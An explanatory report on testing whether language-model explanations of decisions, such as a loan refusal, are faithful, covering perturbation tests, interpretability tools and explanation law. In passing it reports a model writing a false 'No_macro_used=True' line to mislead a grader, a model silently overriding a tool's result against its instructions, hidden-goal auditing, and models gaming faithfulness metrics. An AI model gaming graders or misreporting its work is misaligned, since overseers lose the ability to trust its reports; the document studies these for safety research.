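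The last objection is that deleting the words an explanation cites can create an unnatural input. The model may then fall back on general knowledge and give the same answer, or refuse to answer because the text is odd. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the first outcome is informative, because an explanation is unfaithful if the decision stays the same without the words it cites. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. Changing two features at once also helps address the related assumption that each part of the input contributes independently.

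Test results also depend on how strongly an edit alters the text. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had a language model rate the strength of different edits. They found that changes to the input generally affected models more than changes to the chain of thought, and concluded that models can be compared fairly only on the same type of edit. *Necessary or Sufficient?* likewise found that stronger edits gave higher necessity scores. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

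These replies answer much of the criticism, but all the tests so far still compare some of a model's outputs with others. An explanation can agree with everything the model does on the tested inputs and still misdescribe how the model does it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 conclusion that such tests are better described as measuring self-consistency. For a manager who wants to predict and repair decisions, consistency over the right range of inputs may be enough.

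Herrewijnen and colleagues would put more emphasis on whether explanations help people act, for example by giving a loan officer arguments to weigh. They would not abandon faithfulness, because they agree that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. Better tests of faithfulness are therefore more urgent if explanations are meant to guide action.

### Training models to pass

A measure of faithfulness can also serve as a training target. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They changed the models' questions either by inserting a random word, so that "Jordan stayed late at the office" became "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", or by adding an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They checked which changes altered the model's answer, then rewarded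 the model during training if its explanation mentioned a change that had altered the answer or left out one that had not.

Training used equal numbers of influential and irrelevant changes, so a model that always or never mentioned the change would have earned a reward only half the time and had a correlation of zero. Training raised the Phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to as much as 0.691 on datasets not used in training.

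In a separate experiment, they taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change had altered their decision. The models learned to do this fairly well, but when they had to explain a decision, they still failed to mention the changes they could recognise as having influenced it.

Training on one kind of change did not carry over well to the other. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions. Cheah and colleagues find this interesting because the training had not involved opinions, but the score is low. For comparison, the loan model's two rates of mention would give it 0.14 on a similarly balanced set. Llama showed no such effect when trained on opinions and tested on random words, and Qwen showed none in either direction. A bank that trained a model to disclose the influence of postcodes could not assume that the model would also disclose the influence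 of applicants' names.

Cheah and colleagues determined which changes were influential only once, before training, although training can alter a model's decisions as well as its explanations. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations. A bank could avoid this by using the original model to decide on loans and the trained copy only to explain those decisions, much as Li and colleagues did with predictions about hints, because the old labels would still describe the model making the decisions.

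### The risk of training to the test

A model trained to raise its score on a test can learn to do so in unintended ways. On the 2023 word-insertion test, it could learn to repeat its input. Siegel and colleagues prove that this trick doesn't work on the Phi-CCT, but they suggest others that might. For example, the inserted words are all adjectives and adverbs, so a model could mention only adjectives and adverbs in its explanations. More seriously, if training also rewarded explanations that people liked, a model could learn to be faithful except when people would disapprove of its real reasons. Such cases could be rare, so its average score might hardly fall, but they are the ones the bank most needs to know about.

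Cheah and colleagues looked for two such tricks. They found no significant increase in copying from the prompt, but the explanations did become shorter, especially when the model left the change out. Shorter explanations had less risk of mentioning something irrelevant, so shortening them is a sensible way to earn the reward, but a loan applicant might lose some useful context.

Even genuine improvement on one measure may not extend to others. Sun and colleagues trained three small models on tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps in the chain of thought. Testers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, replace it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. The answer should stay the same after a paraphrase. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on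 a second. Training on a test that removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights improved scores on the others more consistently, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models on the NSG. This seems worth trying, since a model can't raise its score by repeating its input unless doing so helps someone predict the model's behavior. But a developer who trains on any measure should judge the result by a different one, preferably with kinds of change not used in training.

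### Choosing a test

The manager cannot tell from any of these scores why the bank refused a particular applicant. With an average NSG of 37%, the explanation for that applicant could still be thoroughly misleading, so the manager has to rerun the application.

To find out whether a model's explanations conceal a particular factor, such as the postcode, the manager should test pairs of cases that differ only in that factor, and compare whether it changed the decision with whether the explanation mentioned it. The manager should report the correlation between the two, along with how often the explanations mention the postcode when it matters and when it doesn't. "The model mentioned the postcode in 10 of the 50 cases where it mattered" is easier to act on than a correlation of 0.13, and doesn't depend on how many cases the test included where the postcode made no difference.

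If loan officers will use the explanations to predict the model's decisions, the NSG is the closest match, because it measures how much explanations help with such predictions. The bank can draw the related cases from its own past applications. It should also count how often explanations lead every observer to the wrong prediction, since a good average can hide those cases, and it could try the same test with loan officers as observers. The bank might also compare the model's explanations with another model's explanations of the same decisions. If both are equally helpful, the model's explanations are offering general knowledge about lending rather than special knowledge of how it makes decisions.

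The sufficiency test is better when nobody knows what an explanation might be leaving out. A poor result indicates that something is missing but doesn't identify it, so the manager would then look for consistent differences between the applications the model approved and those it refused.

Planted hints are still useful when real applications contain something similar. If brokers attach recommendations to their clients' files, the bank should test whether these sway the model and whether its explanations mention that influence. The manager should first check how many decisions the recommendations change, because the share of those decisions in which the explanation mentions the influence means very little if there are only two or three.

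## Checking an explanation against the model's internal activity

A model's activations can reveal factors in a decision that don't appear in its outputs, including its own explanation. During training, for example, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script without explaining why. When Anthropic's researchers translated its activations into text, the translation described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report the case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

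This check requires access to the model's activations, so a bank that rents its model usually depends on what the developer chooses to investigate and publish. A bank can run open-weight models itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for several of them.

### Features and the paths between them

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and usually no single number stands for "postcode" or "late payment". Many researchers think that a model stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and that the patterns overlap because there are more concepts than numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and has to rebuild each activation from only a few. It might rebuild one activation from the loan application as

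h ≈ 4.1 × feature 210 + 2.7 × feature 8,034 + 0.9 × feature 15,377

Training does not name the features, so a person or another model has to read the texts in which each feature is strongest and work out what they have in common. For feature 8,034, the texts might all be about poor neighbourhoods. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can predict when a feature is active and still describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to. Feature 8,034, for example, might respond to addresses in large cities.

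An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to one output. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph alone was a hypothesis. The swap was a real test, because the original model could have given some other answer. (Anthropic used the same kind of tracing to find out how this model adds 36 and 59.)

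Researchers build these graphs with a replacement model, which has parts that people can inspect and is trained to imitate the original. A graph may therefore describe the replacement better than the original. Analyzing each prompt also takes a lot of expert work.

### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in plain English. Each has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it, called a readout. The activation reconstructor then estimates the original activation from the readout alone.

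If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the reconstruction loss is the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the two lists. Training makes this loss as small as possible. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

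FVE = 1 − (reconstruction loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation)

Suppose that always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor has a loss of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require readable English, and verbalizers that started as plain copies wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They later penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial way of writing. To get the summaries, they had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The readouts thus began as one model's guesses about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

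### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation. An FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the readouts are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "worried about short employment" whenever an activation represented a certain postcode. The reconstructor would learn to turn those words back into the activation for that postcode, so the loss would be low even though the readout was false.

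Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the readouts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information did not depend on odd word choices. This check wouldn't catch the imaginary loan readout, because a French translation would repeat its false statement. Starting from ordinary summaries makes such a mismatch less likely, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

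Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes Chalnev's view that this result mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than Chalnev's method did.

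### A tool that returned the wrong sum

Anthropic found a useful test case while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked the model to work out a simple sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately. A model that silently overrides a tool could also do so when the tool is right.

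The readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed an "ends in 91" feature active on the original problem and an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends in 91" feature contributed more. Rerunning the model with different tool outputs could have shown how much those outputs affected the answer, but not that the model had already worked out its own.

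The readouts also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but the attribution graph doesn't confirm it, because the graph traced only the competing numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, could infer more than the activation contains. It may have picked up signs of a mismatch and added the idea of deception on its own.

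The absence of such references at earlier tokens is also weak evidence. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the readouts from neighbouring tokens contained no reference to this suspicion.

### An English prompt and a Russian answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the readouts referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the readouts repeatedly referred to the language of the coming answer and rarely to any other foreign language.

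The model seemed overly focused on the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining without them would have been a stronger test, but Anthropic learned from the discovery what it needed to repair, which it could not have learned by rerunning the prompts.

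An investigator might have thought of both causes without looking inside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the two behaviours to older Claude models that could not have read Anthropic's paper, and asked for five possible causes. For the tool, Claude Opus 4.5's first guess was the cause Anthropic had found in all ten attempts. For the language switch, its first three guesses included Anthropic's cause in six of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.1's did in all ten. If hypotheses are that easy to generate, the harder task is to find out which one is right.

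### From a repeated theme to a test

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the output for themes and then confirming them by other methods. For the refused loan application, the procedure would be:

1. Produce readouts at many tokens of the application and the answer.
2. Note the themes that recur, and discard claims that the application contradicts.
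3. Turn a theme into a prediction. If "high-risk area" keeps recurring, for example, a different postcode should lower the refusal rate.
4. Test the prediction by changing the application, altering the activations or, if possible, searching the training data.

Recurrence matters because many individual claims are wrong. One readout for a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Another attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were true more often than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. However, researchers can check only claims about the text this way, not claims about the model's state, such as that it was "suspicious".

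Later versions produce fewer invented claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones where it could check them. This made the checkable claims more accurate, but they used it only at the end of training because longer use made the readouts vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of invented claims by modelling the whole range of activations that fit a readout, instead of predicting one. Neither improvement guarantees more accurate claims about the model's reasoning.

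Researchers can test those claims by intervening. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the second line started, the readout mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the readout's rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, which is a form of steering. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The model's plan for the rhyme may also have involved other layers or tokens.

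The edited readout contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The altered activations therefore affected the choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the readout captured a belief about the reward, but Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, could respond in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

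### Checking the concepts that an explanation names

An investigator can take a readout from the model's activations and compare it with what the model said. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's self-explanation instead. It extracts the concepts the explanation names and tests whether those concepts played a part in the computation that produced the answer.

For the loan model, a tester would collect applications with short and long employment histories and take the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups as the direction for "short employment". The tester would then subtract increasing amounts of that direction from the model's activations while it decides. If the probability of refusal hardly changed, the concept would fail the test. An explanation's score is the share of its named concepts that pass.

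Bhan and colleagues used this version on four open-weight models that sorted news articles and legal texts into categories. When the models chose the right category, their explanations' average scores ranged from 53% to 96%. Larger models did not always do better. On news, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 96% and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 74%.

A second version, for questions that take two steps, only checks whether a concept is present in the model's activations. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, for example, a model would normally have to identify Ingmar Bergman first. The test decodes the activations into words and looks for the name given in the explanation. Gemma-2-27B's explanations passed 69% of the time when its answer was right and 60% when it was wrong. Even when models answered correctly, the correct intermediate name was detectable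 only 48% to 65% of the time. When it wasn't detected, the model may have gone straight from the film to the country, or the decoding may have missed the name.

The classification version requires a list of concepts with labelled examples, and it only works for concepts that a simple classifier can detect in the activations. More importantly, the score doesn't account for factors that an explanation leaves out. If the loan model cited a real but minor factor and omitted the postcode, its explanation would score 100%. The bank would still need to check whether the factors that influenced the decision were the ones the explanation mentioned.

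### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders, methods for tracing circuits and several other techniques have produced plausible findings from untrained networks with random weights.

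The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well.

The paper tested this control on BERT, an older language model, using simple classifiers that predicted from the activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers for the same layer in 100 randomised copies. The words of a review reveal a lot about its tone, and some of that information survives random processing. In another experiment, on the locations of places,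 classifiers for the last layers of a trained model did clearly better than those for randomised models, so the control does not reject every result.

For the same reason, if a classifier can read the postcode from the loan model's activations, this gives the credit manager little evidence that the model uses the postcode, since a randomised network would probably preserve it too.

A harder problem is that several explanations may fit equally well. The paper describes a network in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. To tell them apart, a researcher has to force each component to 1 separately while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, which only an explanation with both components predicts. The same problem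 arises when an applicant's short employment and late payment are each enough for a refusal.

When such experiments can't show which explanation is correct, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, along with the uncertainty in the measurements. It exempts work that only generates hypotheses, so a researcher can look for themes in readouts without such a control, but needs one to claim, for example, that the model refused because of the postcode.

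### Whether the tools help with ordinary decisions

An investigator who sees only the text is a good control for a readout. Karvonen and colleagues used this control in the broadest test of these tools so far. They built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

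Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It could consult a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate than they were from the conversation alone. The readouts usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated only 0.6% of the time that the detail caused it. The predictor could not alter the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so the result counts against reading activations but not against interventions like the Texas swap.

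Bazzani and Mossing obtained a similar result with hints. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, a judge used the readout to decide whether the mark had misled it. The judge's accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it much further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

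These tools have done better at uncovering hidden motives. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a secret goal and had automated auditors look for it without access to the model's training data. Auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. Karvonen and colleagues think that implanted behaviour is easier to spot because it fills the activations with ideas that are absent from the prompt. Ordinary behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, which a readout would be expected to mention anyway.

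The loan refusal is ordinary in this sense, because the application states the postcode and the manager can test its effect directly by rerunning the application with another one. Readouts could be more useful for facts that the application does not state. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language from readouts of a few activations than from the essay itself. This shows that the activations contained information the model could not report reliably, but not that the model would use that information in a decision. If the readouts for a refused applicant kept suggesting a nationality that the file did not state, the manager could look for the details that suggested it, change them and run the application again.

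## Giving the explanation to the person affected or the person in charge

The reruns showed the credit manager that the postcode contributed most to the refusal and that the model's stated reason was wrong. The applicant needs to know this to contest the refusal, or to change something and get a different answer next time. The loan officer reviewing the case needs to know it to decide whether to accept the model's answer or overrule it. Several laws give the applicant a right to an explanation, but the research on how explanations affect decisions is mostly about people in the officer's position.

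### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

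The leading case on what that phrase requires is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the information it sent her, her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

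The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but a company must still explain its system even if it is complex. A company that claims trade secrets cannot refuse outright and must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

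In a paragraph directly relevant to the credit manager's reruns, the Court said that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2017. However, the Court left the decision to the Austrian court, so a bank can't assume that such an explanation will always be enough.

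The model's own explanation would not be enough by itself. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and "employment history too short" describes a principle that had no clear effect on this refusal. Even a correct reason would have needed testing before being given.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. That argument is weaker if the officer simply confirms the model's output. In CK's case the phone company refused the contract, but the agency that had assessed her still had to explain its assessment.

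### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, even when those decisions are not fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already provides this right. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

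Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. For the group that includes credit assessment, they now apply from December 2, 2027. According to a working document that the Council of the EU produced during the negotiations, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can use the article before then. Systems already in service when the rules take effect are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that introduced its loan model in 2026 and did not significantly change the design might therefore never have to give an explanation under this article.

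BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the ruling in CK's case should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. It calls for official guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request. The argument is reasonable, but BEUC overstates it by saying that the two laws use the same wording. The GDPR refers to the logic involved, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The loan model can't explain its role because it has no information about what the officer did with its answer. It also left out the postcode, which is surely a main element.

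### Credit notices in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. When they refuse credit, they must send the applicant a statement of reasons, usually called an adverse-action notice. The CFPB (2024), the federal consumer finance regulator, explained that the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025, but this duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

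"Employment history too short" could mislead the reader because it is specific and would look normal in such a notice. After the reruns, the bank could hardly call it a principal reason, and a notice that omitted the postcode would be inaccurate.

An American applicant who learned about the postcode would also have fewer ways to use that information than before. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that, since July 21, 2026, Regulation B no longer supports claims of disparate impact, which concern rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A lender's use of postcodes could well be such a rule, so the applicant might have to show intentional discrimination or rely on another law. Orrick lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to send notices.

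### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the credit manager writes to the applicant using only the model's words:

> We have refused your application because your employment history is too short. You have been in your present job for 14 months.

A letter based on the reruns would be longer:

> An automated system refused your application. It received your income, your time in your job, your payment record and your postcode. To find out what affected the decision, we changed one detail at a time and ran each version 100 times. The system refused your original application 88 times, the version with five years in your job 84 times, and the version with another postcode 31 times. Your postcode therefore had a large effect, but we found no clear effect from your time in the job. We did not test the effect of your income or the late payment on your record.

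Both letters would also say how to ask for a review by a member of staff.

The first letter is easier to read and seems to offer a plan, which is to stay in the job and apply again. But the applicant would have to wait another 46 months to reach five years in the job, and the model would then most likely refuse them again. Contesting the decision would not help much either. The applicant might send proof of steady work in earlier jobs, and the officer would consider it, but nobody would mention the postcode.

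With the second letter, the applicant can check that the bank has the right postcode and have it corrected if it's wrong. They can ask why the bank allows postcodes to count, request a decision that ignores theirs, or take the figures to a regulator. The letter is less useful as advice on getting a loan, because few people would move house to get one. The manager could add a more practical change, such as reaching the income at which the model usually approves this applicant, as long as the letter still mentions the postcode.

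The second letter also tells the applicant that the model approved the same application in 12 of 100 runs. The applicant could reasonably ask the bank to run it again. Five more runs would have a 47% chance of producing at least one approval (1 − 0.88⁵). The bank has no good answer to this request, and would do better not to let a single run decide a loan.

A bank that knows enough to write the second letter should have an officer reconsider the application before sending the letter. The letter explains the refusal without justifying it, and the bank probably can't justify refusing someone because of their postcode.

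### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An officer's review protects the applicant only if the officer can tell when the model is wrong. To study this, researchers give people a task along with an AI's answers, some of which are wrong. They count how often people follow the right answers and correct the wrong ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation as text or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out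 of 5 after the explanation, so the explanations made them more confident but not more accurate.

In the second study, 100 students in five groups each solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Students who read a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability it gave each option corrected 37.5%. The format may not have caused this difference, because the two groups also saw answers from different models. A test across the four groups that had help from the AI fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .055).

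Students who saw probabilities also followed the AI's correct answers less often, 75.8% of the time compared with 84.2% for those who read explanations. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, so overall accuracy was

0.6 × share of right answers followed + 0.4 × share of wrong answers corrected

This gives 60.5% with probabilities and 57.0% with explanations, a much smaller gap. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, explanations would have done better, with 77.4% against 72.0%. A bank choosing between the two would need to know how often its model is wrong and decide whether refusing a good applicant is worse than lending to a bad one.

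Explanations clearly helped in the third study, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions out of ten. Students who read its explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers, and they also followed its correct answers more often. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% with answers only, 55.5% with explanations by human experts, and 47.0% with probabilities. The probabilities may not have helped because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

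Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, though the studies also used different models. This may not help the bank, even though a loan application is mostly text. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, and a sound argument is useful even if the model reached its answer in some other way. The explanation "Employment history too short" allows a much weaker check. The officer can confirm that the file lists 14 months of employment, but not that this led to the refusal. The explanation is therefore likely to make the officer more confident in a decision that depended on the postcode.

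Showing the model's uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model, found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Showing it for the relations in an answer made them less likely to click links or search the web to check the answer.

### What to show the loan officer

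The officer should see the rerun results, including the refusal rate with a different postcode. The manager should explain that 88 refusals in 100 runs show how consistently the model refuses this application. They don't mean the refusal has an 88% chance of being right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

It may also help to have the officer decide from a copy of the file without the postcode before seeing the model's answer. In the first puzzle study, students with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when it differed from their own, while those with the highest confidence switched 35.9% of the time. An officer who has already formed a firm view may also be hard to sway. This helps only when the model is wrong, and Cohen and colleagues caution that people who resist an AI's answer are not necessarily judging it well.

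The participants in all three studies were students, and none saw rerun results, so the bank should run its own trial. It could give officers past applications for which experienced staff have agreed on the right decision, along with the model's answers, some of which are wrong. Some officers would see the model's stated reason and others the rerun results. The bank should record both how often each group corrects wrong answers and how often it overrules right ones, because officers who overruled every refusal would catch every wrong refusal.

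## Correcting a model through its instructions

If the credit manager had believed the loan model's stated reason, "employment history too short", the obvious remedy would have been to add a line to the system prompt, such as "Twelve months in a job is long enough". Going by the reruns, even a line that made the model treat 14 months exactly as it treats five years would have reduced refusals only from 88 in 100 to about 84, and the postcode would still have affected decisions.

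The line could also have done harm. Job length may matter for other applicants, and the bank would have relaxed that standard for no good reason. The model might also have cited the late payment instead of job length only because the prompt now ruled out job length. A manager who judged the repair by the new explanations would then have thought it had worked.

The bank can either remove the postcode from the application or tell the model to ignore it. Removing it is more certain to work, because the model cannot respond to text it never receives, although an employer's address may still suggest where the applicant lives. An instruction leaves the postcode in the text, where it can still affect the activations, so the manager would have to rerun both versions of the application with the instruction in place to see whether the gap between them had closed.

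### An explanation that people could edit

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether accurate explanations help people correct a system. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder by counting words. It estimated how typical a word was of hockey messages as

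Pr(word | hockey) = (p + F) ÷ (the sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in messages already known to be about hockey, and p is normally 1. The program multiplied these probabilities for all the words in a message, took the size of each folder into account, and chose the folder with the higher result. Its explanation showed the words it had used, the weight of each and the folder sizes. Users could add or remove words, or drag a word's bar upwards to raise p.

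The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from only ten messages. Forty saw the explanations and could edit them, while the other 37 could only label messages. The first group's classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the second group's. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and its maximum is 1. People in the first group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked.

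Labelling did better when the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The group without explanations then averaged 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the group with them, because its members had labelled 182 messages each instead of 47. Many examples can evidently make up for not knowing how a system works.

The first group received the explanations and the editing tools together, so the study can't show how much the explanations alone contributed. The explanations were also faithful by design, and each correction directly changed the formula, whereas with a language model the explanation and the correction are both just text.

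Newer experiments with language models have tested parts of this process, with less encouraging results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) used a language model to rewrite Python error messages. Programmers responded well to the rewritten messages, but did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster.

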